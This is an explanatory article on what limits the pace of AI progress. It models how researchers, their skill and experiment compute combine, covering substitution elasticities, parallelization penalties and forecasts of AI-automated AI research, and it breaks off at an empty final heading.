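# Bottlenecks in AI progress: how researchers, their skill and computing power set the pace

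## What does it mean for AI progress to have a bottleneck?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves mainly because developers train models with more computing power, or "compute", and researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same amount. Adding computing power mostly takes money, chips and electricity. Finding better methods takes researchers, their skill and experience, and computing power for experiments. An input is a bottleneck when adding more of the others gains little while that input stays fixed. How fast AI will improve, and how much AI systems that do research could speed it up, depends partly on which inputs are scarce and how far the others can make up for them.

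### Where progress comes from

Training a language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

Progress in methods is harder to see than growth in computing power, because nobody can count ideas the way they count chips. Researchers measure it by how much training compute it saves. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and software progress is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If a new method lets a developer reach last year's level of capability with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

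The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better data counts too. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computing power to train, not counting the computing power used to train the larger model. Ho thinks better data accounts for most recent software progress.

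Estimates of the overall pace differ widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This figure covers only the first stage of training and one modest level of performance. Ho's best guess for everything that goes into training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because companies no longer publish how much computing power their models take.

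The two sources multiply, so a developer with five times the computing power and ten times the efficiency can train as if it had fifty times the computing power. But they are not fully separate, because some methods improve efficiency mostly at large scale. In one set of experiments that Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less computing power than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. What looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore partly be a few old ideas that save more computing power as training runs grow.

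### What researchers do, and what the chips are for

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. The researchers described a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, reading the result and starting again.

One task from those interviews is to reduce the computation that attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, needs on long texts. A researcher has an idea for a version that skips most of the word pairs. Someone then writes the code, puts the new part into an existing model and fixes the errors. The team trains the altered model, compares it with the original, and has to decide what the difference means, because a bad score may come from a bad idea or from a bug. If the result is good, the team tries again at a larger scale,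 and the few changes that still help go into the next model the company releases.

Owen's interviewees suggested that coming up with an idea takes little of a project's time, while coding and debugging take a lot. One had spent at least a month on variants of a more efficient attention mechanism. That was in 2024, and models now do a good deal of the coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the work between two jobs that overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs going, fix bugs and build datasets. The workshop found AI most useful for the engineering. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories.

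Such lists matter because a single step can be the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's working time and a tool makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets through at most twice as many cycles, since thinking, waiting for runs to finish and interpreting them take as long as before.

The loop uses computing power in three places. Test runs use experiment compute. The final run, which produces the model a company releases, uses training compute. Running a model after training uses inference compute, whether the model is answering a customer or writing code for a researcher.

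The final training run is the best-known part of developing a model, but it accounts for a small share of the spending on computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on computing power for research and development. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The remainder includes generating artificial training data and training models that are never released, as well as experiments. The figures also measure dollars rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, most of the computing power these companies bought for development went into finding out what to build.

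Inference is the fastest-changing use of computing power. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between development and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); a year earlier, more had gone to development. Developers now use inference for research as well as to serve customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new model family, reported that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the share itself, which must have started at 1% or less and could still be small.

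### Complements, substitutes and the scarce input

A bakery has one oven that can bake 100 loaves an hour and two bakers who can each shape 30, so it makes 60 loaves an hour. If the bakers work 1% more, the bakery makes 1% more bread. Economists call the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed an elasticity. Here the elasticity of bread output with respect to labour is 1, and with respect to oven space it is 0, because the oven is already partly empty.

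If the bakery hires two more bakers, the four can shape 120 loaves, but the oven holds only 100. The oven is now the bottleneck, so more labour adds nothing, while more oven space adds bread one for one. Buying a second oven would make the bakers the bottleneck again.

Ovens and bakers are complements, since each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. A gas oven and an electric oven are substitutes because either bakes the same loaf, so a bakery short of one can buy the other. Most pairs of inputs fall between these extremes. For example, a skilled baker might get 110 loaves out of an oven meant for 100 by packing the trays more tightly, which substitutes a little skill for equipment.

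The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. In the standard models, if σ is below 1, increasing one input while the other stays fixed brings output towards a ceiling. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, although at exactly 1 the gains from each extra unit keep shrinking.

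An AI team can have a bottleneck just as the bakery does. Suppose 100 researchers can each prepare one experiment a week, but the team has only enough chips to run 20. Chips are the bottleneck, so hiring another 100 people would mainly lengthen the queue. The team would probably still gain something, since it should learn more by picking the best 20 experiments from 200 than from 100, and the extra people could catch mistakes before they waste a run. But its progress would fall well short of doubling. A team of 10 with chips for 100 experiments a week is short of researchers instead. More chips would sit idle or run tests that nobody has thought about much, while another ten good researchers would help a lot.

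The main dispute is over how much better-chosen experiments could speed up progress. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time experiments take would hold progress back even if AI supplied abundant labour. They also thought that this labour could get far more out of the same chips, through better designs and smaller tests, and that progress might run 2 to 20 times faster. That range leaves the size of the bottleneck very uncertain, but even the low end has progress speeding up despite it.

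Besides labour and experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues name inference compute, training compute and data as inputs that could be the bottleneck at a given time.

### Bottlenecks move

The inputs to AI research grow at very different rates, so today's shortage doesn't reliably predict the next one. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues show that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a company's computing power quadrupled each year while its staff grew 2.5-fold, the middle of that range, its computing power per employee would rise by about 60% a year. Within a few years, a team that started with too few chips could have too few people instead.

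That holds only if experiments stay the same size. If a useful test had to be as large as the biggest training runs, which grow fivefold a year, the number of tests the same company could run would fall by a fifth each year despite its new chips. So at the same growth rates, the company could have more computing power to spare each year or less, depending on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn anything from it about the largest models.

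A company that uses AI models as researchers can add labour as fast as it can add inference compute, without hiring anyone, and experiments may then become the scarce input again. The models also run on chips that could have run experiments or served customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing three- to fourfold. The two rates are difficult to compare, but a gap of that size would make every experiment cost more in lost sales.

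### Ideas get harder to find

A bottleneck is one reason why more research effort may bring little. Economists have documented another, falling research productivity, which can occur even when no single input is short. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) starts by equating a technology's growth rate with the number of researchers times their productivity. If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, their productivity must be falling.

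Their best-known case is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. The industry kept this up for more than four decades, but by 2014 doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Estimates of the increase in research range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on whose research spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues found the same trend elsewhere. Productivity in research on crop yields fell by about 5% a year, and in the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth.

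There is a fair objection to the title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Chips went through some 25 doublings in that time, as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out, which makes them about 32 million times as dense. It is not surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two, and exponential growth may not be the natural yardstick. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, remarking that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The concession matters little for AI, because forecasts of AI progress usually assume that algorithmic efficiency will keep multiplying by a similar factor every year, and they therefore depend on how much research effort that growth requires.

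A team short of chips can relieve that bottleneck by buying more, but a team whose ideas are getting harder to find has to keep adding both people and chips just to maintain its pace. AI developers have been adding both, so their rapid software progress so far is not evidence that a constant effort would sustain it.

The chip study cannot settle the question for AI because its measure of researchers combines salaries with spending on laboratory equipment. Bloom and colleagues divided the research budgets of several dozen chip firms and equipment makers by the wage of a highly educated worker to get a number of "effective researchers". This works well for testing whether research in general has become less productive, but it cannot show what happens when one input grows much faster than another, as labour might if AI systems supplied most of it.

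What function relates AI progress to the number of researchers, their skill and their computing power for experiments? How could anyone measure it when companies publish so little about their spending and its results? If AI systems improve AI, would progress keep speeding up without more people or chips, or would whichever input stayed scarce slow it down?

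## What function turns researchers, skill and compute into progress?

Economists had a formula for how research effort produces new ideas long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published it in 1995, and it is now the standard model of research in growth economics. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for an AI company as

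dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time, such as a year. F is research effort, a single number that combines labour and experiment compute. The constant θ (theta) converts units of effort into units of efficiency.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress in the same year. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the progress, because some teams duplicate each other's work and some questions can't be answered until others are.

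The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If effort is constant and φ is 0, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, say from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4. Percentage growth therefore slows, from 100% in the first year to 50% in the second and 33% in the third. If φ were 1, constant effort would give constant percentage growth. Above 1, growth would speed up even with the same people and chips, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more work, as Bloom and colleagues found in chips and crops.

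Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · F^λ / A^(1−φ)

For growth to stay steady, F^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). If φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, then once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, the company needs ten times its original effort to keep the same percentage growth, because the square root of 100 is 10. If λ = 0.5, it needs a hundred times the effort. The returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), combine the two exponents. With φ still at 0.5, r is 2 when λ = 1, so each doubling of effort supports two doublings of efficiency. When λ = 0.5, r is 1, so each doubling of effort supports one doubling of efficiency.

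Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write β for 1 − φ, so their r is λ/β. They calculate that when effort changes, the growth of efficiency gets halfway to its new long-run value, r times the growth of effort, in a matter of months if inputs keep growing at their recent rate.

### Combining labour and compute

How badly a shortage of one input hurts depends on what goes on inside F. Most of the literature uses the CES function:

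F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is effective labour. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so ρ is negative when labour and compute are complements and positive when they are substitutes. Doubling both inputs doubles F, which economists call constant returns to scale.

If we measure both inputs relative to today's amounts, then K = L = 1 and F = 1 today. The weight γ is then the percentage increase in F from 1% more compute, starting from today's mix, and 1 − γ is the percentage increase from 1% more labour.

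At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ gets close to 0 the result gets close to

F = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function. Each input has a fixed exponent, so a 1% increase in labour always raises F by the same percentage, however much labour there already is.

Suppose γ = 0.5, λ = 1, and a company gets ten times the labour with no more compute. If ρ is −0.5, L^ρ is 1/√10, or 0.316. Averaging that with 1 for compute gives 0.658, and raising 0.658 to the power −2 gives 2.3. So ten times the labour makes progress 2.3 times as fast. The same calculation for other values gives these multiples of today's pace:

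| Substitution between labour and compute | 2× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| σ = 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |

The four cases give similar results when labour doubles, so a company that doubled its research staff, kept the same chips and saw its pace rise by 40% would have learned almost nothing about σ. When labour rises a hundredfold, the highest figure is nine times the lowest. This makes it hard to borrow σ from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that economists often estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could raise research labour by several orders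 of magnitude. It adds that economists use the CES form mainly because its mathematics is convenient, and that nobody has tested it over anything like that range.

The effect of adding more labour also shows that a bottleneck sets in gradually. At today's mix, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the pace in every row. After a hundredfold increase in labour, another 1% adds 0.9% if σ is 2, 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas, less than 0.3% if ρ is −0.2, and less than 0.1% if ρ is −0.5.

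### Where the ceiling comes from

The limits in the last column follow from the negative exponent. When ρ is below 0, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The labour term drops out and leaves

F → [γK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) · K

With K = 1 and γ = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 0.5^(−2) = 4 for ρ = −0.5. When ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without bound, so output has no ceiling. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling either.

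The ceiling limits the pace of progress, but not how far algorithmic efficiency can eventually rise. A company at a ceiling of 4 would keep making progress four times as fast as today until falling research productivity slowed it down. The ceiling is proportional to K, so a company that doubles its experiment compute doubles its maximum pace.

When ρ is close to 0, small changes in it move the ceiling a great deal. Forethought's calculations, also with equal weights, put the ceiling at 102 for ρ = −0.15 and at 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. A ceiling that high may also have little practical effect, because the pace approaches it slowly as labour grows. Even at ρ = −0.2, where the ceiling is 32, a millionfold increase in labour would bring the pace to only about 24.

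Forethought treats the weight γ as less important than ρ and fixes it at 0.5, but γ matters about as much for the size of the ceiling. If γ is 0.25, the ceiling rises from 32 to 1,024 for ρ = −0.2 and from 4 to 16 for ρ = −0.5. If γ is 0.75, the ceilings fall to 4.2 and 1.8. A low γ describes a company that is short of researchers today, so it can gain a lot from adding more before compute holds it back. Two people who agree completely on how well labour replaces compute could therefore still disagree 200-fold about the maximum pace, because they disagree about which input is scarcer now.

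A parallelization penalty lowers all of these numbers. With λ = 0.5, the pace is the square root of F. In the row for ρ = −0.2, ten times the labour then gives a pace of 1.7 instead of 2.8, a hundred times gives 2.4 instead of 6.0, and the ceiling drops from 32 to 5.7. This version assumes that researchers get in each other's way and that running more experiments at once is wasteful too. The penalty therefore also applies to compute, and quadrupling both inputs only doubles the pace. To penalize labour alone, one could instead take its square root before it enters F. A hundred times the labour would then count as ten times, for a pace of 2.8, and the ceiling would stay at 32.

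### What goes into labour

Effective labour depends on how good the researchers are as well as on how many there are. The simplest way to write this is

L = N · q

where N is the number of researchers and q is their average quality, which depends on talent and experience. If a team of 100 with q = 1 hires another 100 people who are 60% as productive, N doubles but q falls to 0.8, so L rises only 1.6-fold. Fast-growing companies may well have this problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that the number of people working on the capabilities of language models roughly tripled each year while labour adjusted for quality only doubled. That would mean average quality fell by a third a year.

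Most published versions leave out q and treat researchers as equally skilled. Whitfill and Wu use headcount and list this among their limitations. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, also use headcount, and assume that differences in skill amount to a fixed factor that a constant in the formula can absorb. They support this assumption by showing that pay in the relevant occupations has stayed at a constant premium over average pay since 1970.

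If q never changed, leaving it out would only change the units of labour. But a steady premium across a whole occupation is weak evidence that q is constant at a few companies competing for the same small group of people. If average quality has fallen, the headcount overstates how much labour grew, and a study based on it will understate what labour contributes. The economic estimates of σ have a similar gap. Forethought notes that they come from firms adding more workers, so they don't measure what happens when workers become smarter or think faster.

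The formula L = N · q makes the strong assumption that ten times better researchers are worth exactly as much as ten times more researchers. Under this assumption, if ρ is −0.5, no amount of skill could make progress more than four times as fast with today's compute. This limit seems reasonable for skill at writing code, since faster coding only gets experiments into the queue for compute sooner. It is much less obvious for skill at choosing which experiments to run.

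The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI systems will automate AI research, therefore separates coding from research taste. Automating coding makes a project faster at implementing experiments. Better research taste makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, so each experiment yields more. One can write the pace of progress as T · F, where taste T multiplies the whole of F. Doubling T doubles the pace whatever the mix of labour and compute. With ρ = −0.5, it also lifts the ceiling from 4 to 8, while doubling q inside F raises the pace by only 37%.

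So where skill enters a model can matter more than the value of σ. Both placements are probably partly right, because researchers do both kinds of work. How much the best researchers get out of an experiment is an empirical question.

Labour also consists of different tasks, and a shortage of one can limit the gains from more of another, as with labour and compute. In a note on how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, splits research work into code and everything else. The simplest version of its model combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function in which the exponent on code is the share of time that researchers spend coding. If that share is half and AI makes code output ten times as large, labour rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If labour and compute combine in the same way with equal weights, the pace of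 progress rises by a factor of √3.2, or about 1.8.

This allows a larger gain than the calculation in which a coding tool that works instantly could at most double the number of research cycles. That calculation assumed that researchers would still need the same amount of code for each result. Under Cobb-Douglas, they change how they work when code becomes easier to produce, perhaps by building more analysis tools or testing more variants, and the gain has no fixed limit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, makes the stricter assumption. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people move to the rest, and labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). With half of the tasks automated, labour on each remaining task doubles.

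### How large are the exponents?

Many researchers use Cobb-Douglas because, besides λ, it needs only one number, the split between labour and compute. They have arrived at that number in very different ways.

Greenblatt asked how much slower researchers at AI companies would work if they had a tenth of their compute and had adapted to it. Based on guesses and some poll questions, Greenblatt thought they would be about 2.5 times slower. In a Cobb-Douglas function, cutting compute tenfold divides the pace by 10^γ. Setting 10^γ to 2.5 gives a γ of about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. Greenblatt later used 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which implies a 2.8-fold slowdown.

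Researchers can answer the slowdown question from experience, and their answer is more informative than the exponents. A team with a tenth of the compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as a team with ten times the labour, but is a tenth of the size. So under constant returns (λ = 1), if the team with less compute keeps 40% of the pace, ten times the labour must give four times the pace, whatever σ is. But a poll about losing compute cannot settle what happens when labour becomes abundant, because the effect of larger increases depends heavily on ρ. With γ adjusted each time to fit the 2.5-fold slowdown, a hundred times the labour gives 16 times the pace under Cobb-Douglas, 12 times if ρ is −0.2 and 8.6 times if ρ is −0.5. However much labour is added, the pace can rise without limit under Cobb-Douglas, but by at most about 208 times if ρ is −0.2 and 14 times if ρ is −0.5.

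Douglas and Verstyuk take their exponents from company accounts. If production is Cobb-Douglas and firms choose inputs sensibly at competitive prices, an input's exponent equals its share of the value produced. In American research and development organisations, capital gets about 20% of that value and staff get the rest, so they give computing power an exponent of 0.20. If computing power doubles every two years, it then contributes one doubling of output every ten years, roughly the rate at which AI papers and patents have grown. However, they measure output by papers, patents and benchmark scores, not by algorithmic efficiency. The typical research organisation also buys far fewer chips than an AI developer. By the same rule, a company that spent three dollars on experiments for every dollar on researchers would have a compute exponent of 0.75.

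Kwa's model has separate exponents for labour and compute that add up to between 0.8 and 1. Labour's exponent makes up 12% to 35% of that total. Kwa describes this range as an educated guess based on other models and on asking around.

If the exponents add up to 1, ten times the labour with fixed compute makes progress 6.3 times as fast with Douglas and Verstyuk's numbers, 3.5 to 4 times as fast with Greenblatt's, and 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast with Kwa's. All of these figures use the Cobb-Douglas function, and none comes from observing how an AI company's progress changed when its labour or compute did. They range from 1.3 to 6.3, whereas the rows for σ range only from 2.3 to 4.3 at the same tenfold increase, so agreeing on Cobb-Douglas would still leave much of the dispute open.

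Cobb-Douglas also implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited speed, even with the same few researchers. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project avoided it for this reason and made the two inputs slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.15. Kwa finds the implication less strange than it sounds, since developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within weeks. METR's note also argues that the choice hardly affects its forecast, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. That holds at the lower end of the range, where, with equal weights, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the pace under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9 times if ρ is −0.15. With a hundred times the labour, the figures are 10 and 6.8, a gap that would matter in a forecast of the fastest scenarios.

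The exponents explain why a large speed-up in one kind of work can produce a modest speed-up overall. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI had sped up all research labour 1.6-fold, an exponent of 0.55 would reduce the effect to 1.3-fold. The effect is smaller still because engineering is only part of research labour and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

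Cunningham and colleagues replace this chain with a single elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%. This means they don't have to choose a σ or an exponent for each step. But they have almost no evidence for the elasticity's value, because studies of how much AI speeds people up don't report the improvement in capabilities in a form that can be used to estimate it.

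### What counts as the compute input?

So far K has been the raw amount of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu's alternative is to count how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x · K / K_train

K_train is training compute. If a company has as much compute for experiments as for training, it can run one experiment at full scale. If it can learn just as much from runs a thousandth of that size, it can run a thousand of them, and x is 1,000. In this version, E replaces K inside F.

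If a company gets ten times as much compute for both experiments and training but keeps the same researchers, its pace rises 3.2-fold in the raw version with equal Cobb-Douglas weights. In the near-frontier version, E and the pace stay the same, because each useful experiment now needs ten times as much compute. Better algorithms don't raise the pace in this version either. They let a team do more with each experiment, but they make the frontier model more capable by the same proportion, so the number of experiments at the frontier doesn't change.

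This version is plausible to the extent that researchers have to test ideas at scale before trusting them. The Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the training run, which suggests that they sometimes must. The weak point is that Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that nobody gets better at predicting large runs from small ones. Skilled researchers do get better at this. If x rises as they improve, they can run more experiments on the same chips, and some of what looks like a compute bottleneck is a shortage of skill. The choice between K and E matters a lot because Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1 depending on which they use.

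Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further and make experiment compute the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^φ · K^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In this formula, hiring researchers or adding AI systems that do research has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues justify the formula by saying that compute may be the main bottleneck and that the formula simplifies forecasting. They acknowledge that it rules out AI systems speeding up progress through their own labour, so it can be a good approximation only until that begins to happen.

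They use it to forecast time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. An appendix adds labour through a Cobb-Douglas function. The forecast stays the same if the growth of labour slows along with that of compute, as it might if both depend on the same investment. It would change a great deal if AI labour kept growing while purchases of chips slowed.

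Another Jones-style version allows past ideas to make both inputs more productive. It multiplies labour and compute by separate powers of A:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (A^a · K)^(γλ) · (A^b · L)^((1−γ)λ)

The exponent a measures how much more experimentation a fixed stock of chips allows as algorithms improve. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a team can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, which corresponds to a = 1. In the near-frontier version, this gain cancels out, which corresponds to a = 0.

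The exponent b measures how much better algorithms add to research labour. In most sciences it is close to 0, since a discovery about crops, for example, does not increase the number of agronomists. In AI it could be large, because once AI systems can replace researchers, doubling the systems' efficiency allows twice as many to run on the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that research labour is then proportional to the level of software, so b is 1.

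With K and L fixed, the exponents of A add up to φ + λ[γa + (1−γ)b], which replaces φ in the basic law. Suppose φ = 0, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If neither input benefits from better algorithms, the total is 0 and percentage growth falls quickly. If only labour benefits, with b = 1, the total is 0.5 and growth falls more slowly. If both benefit in full, the total is 1, and efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate without any more people or chips.

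## How much does adding more researchers help?

Under the formula L = N · q, a hundred researchers are exactly ten times as useful as ten. That would be about right for most kinds of production: a baker who opens an identical second bakery makes twice as much bread. But the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical research teams could spend the year doing the same work, and a second blueprint for the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they do different things and can combine their results.

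The parallelization penalty λ puts a number on the loss. If skill and compute stay fixed, N times as many researchers do N^λ times as much useful work in the same period:

| λ | 2× researchers | 10× researchers | 100× researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These figures are multiples of research labour. Progress rises by less because the larger team shares the same chips. With equal Cobb-Douglas weights on labour and compute, a team ten times as large makes progress 3.2 times as fast if λ is 1, 2.2 times as fast if it is 0.7 and 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.4.

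### Duplication, meetings and waiting

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random to test this month. Ten researchers will test nine or ten different ideas, so they duplicate almost no work. A hundred researchers will test about 63, and a thousand will test practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6.

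Real researchers may overlap more than this, because the same ideas look promising to everyone. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) is a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland about AI companies with different workforces. One reader discussing it suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. *Academia x Industry* (2026) also warns that research yields less when groups rediscover the same things in parallel, but adds that groups working on the same problem will probably use different strategies, which they could combine. Some repetition is also useful because a second team can catch a bug that the first one missed.

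Researchers can avoid duplicating work by telling each other what they are doing, but this takes time. Under Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on, the time spent communicating grows with the square of the team's size. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of colleagues, and a team of 100 has 4,950. If everyone spent 1% of their working time on each colleague, people in a team of 10 would have 91% of their time left for research, compared with 51% in a team of 50 and 1% in a team of 100. Companies avoid this by splitting large teams into groups that mostly talk among themselves, but the groups then duplicate some of each other's work.

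Some work also has to happen in order. Researchers can't sensibly choose the next experiment until they have read the results of the last one, however many researchers there are. Amdahl's law, from computer design, shows how much such steps limit the overall speedup. If a fraction f of a job goes S times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science with an example in which 40% of the work goes 90 times as fast. The whole then goes only about 65% faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Instant coding could at most double the number of research cycles for the same reason.

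Amdahl's law is too pessimistic for a whole company because it assumes a single job of fixed size. A company with ten times the staff can start more projects instead of assigning everyone to the old ones. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a counterpart, Gustafson's law, in which the size of the problem grows with the resources. How much the extra projects help depends on whether their results can be combined. Two changes to a training method may each work alone but fail when used together, and then someone has to resolve the conflict before either goes into the next model.

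### What studies of research find

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled economists' published estimates of λ for research in general and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a field would need 32 times the resources to double its pace. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results are not a fair sample of all results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour, and lower in those that covered only rich countries.

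The average estimate of λ, 0.2, is probably too low for AI research. If a study measures research effort badly, the link between effort and results looks weaker than it is, which pushes the estimate towards zero. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for this kind of error, so bad measurement may well explain part of the low average.

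Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, list several problems with measures of research effort. When a field's spending doubles, part of the money goes to higher prices and salaries, so the amount of research less than doubles. If a study counts patents as an input, a change in patent law can look like a change in effort. It is also often unclear whose work to count. For chess programs, it could be the few people who build the best ones or everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, so a very low estimate of λ may reflect poor data as much as wasted work.

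Leaving out an input can also make the estimate too high. Experiment compute at AI companies has grown along with their staff, so a study that counts only staff will attribute to them some of the progress that came from added compute.

Even perfect data on a steadily growing field would not be enough to determine λ. If research effort and efficiency both grow by 50% a year, the returns to research, r, are 1, but λ = 1 with φ = 0 fits the data exactly as well as λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.6. The two cases differ in their results only when effort changes suddenly. If effort rose tenfold overnight, progress would at first be 10 times as fast with λ = 1 and 2.5 times as fast with λ = 0.4, but research budgets rarely jump like that.

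Forecasters have therefore had to guess. Forethought uses 0.6 in its model of AI systems improving AI software, and says in a footnote that it isn't aware of good evidence for this value. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used 0.7. A comment on *Slow corporations* describes 0.4 as around the harshest penalty its writer had heard of, probably from studies of software engineering. Sequeira and Neves found an even harsher average of 0.2.

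The choice of λ matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a criticism of Davidson's model, finds that cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years under the model's best-guess settings. A reply puts the delay at two or three years under other settings.

### More researchers or faster ones

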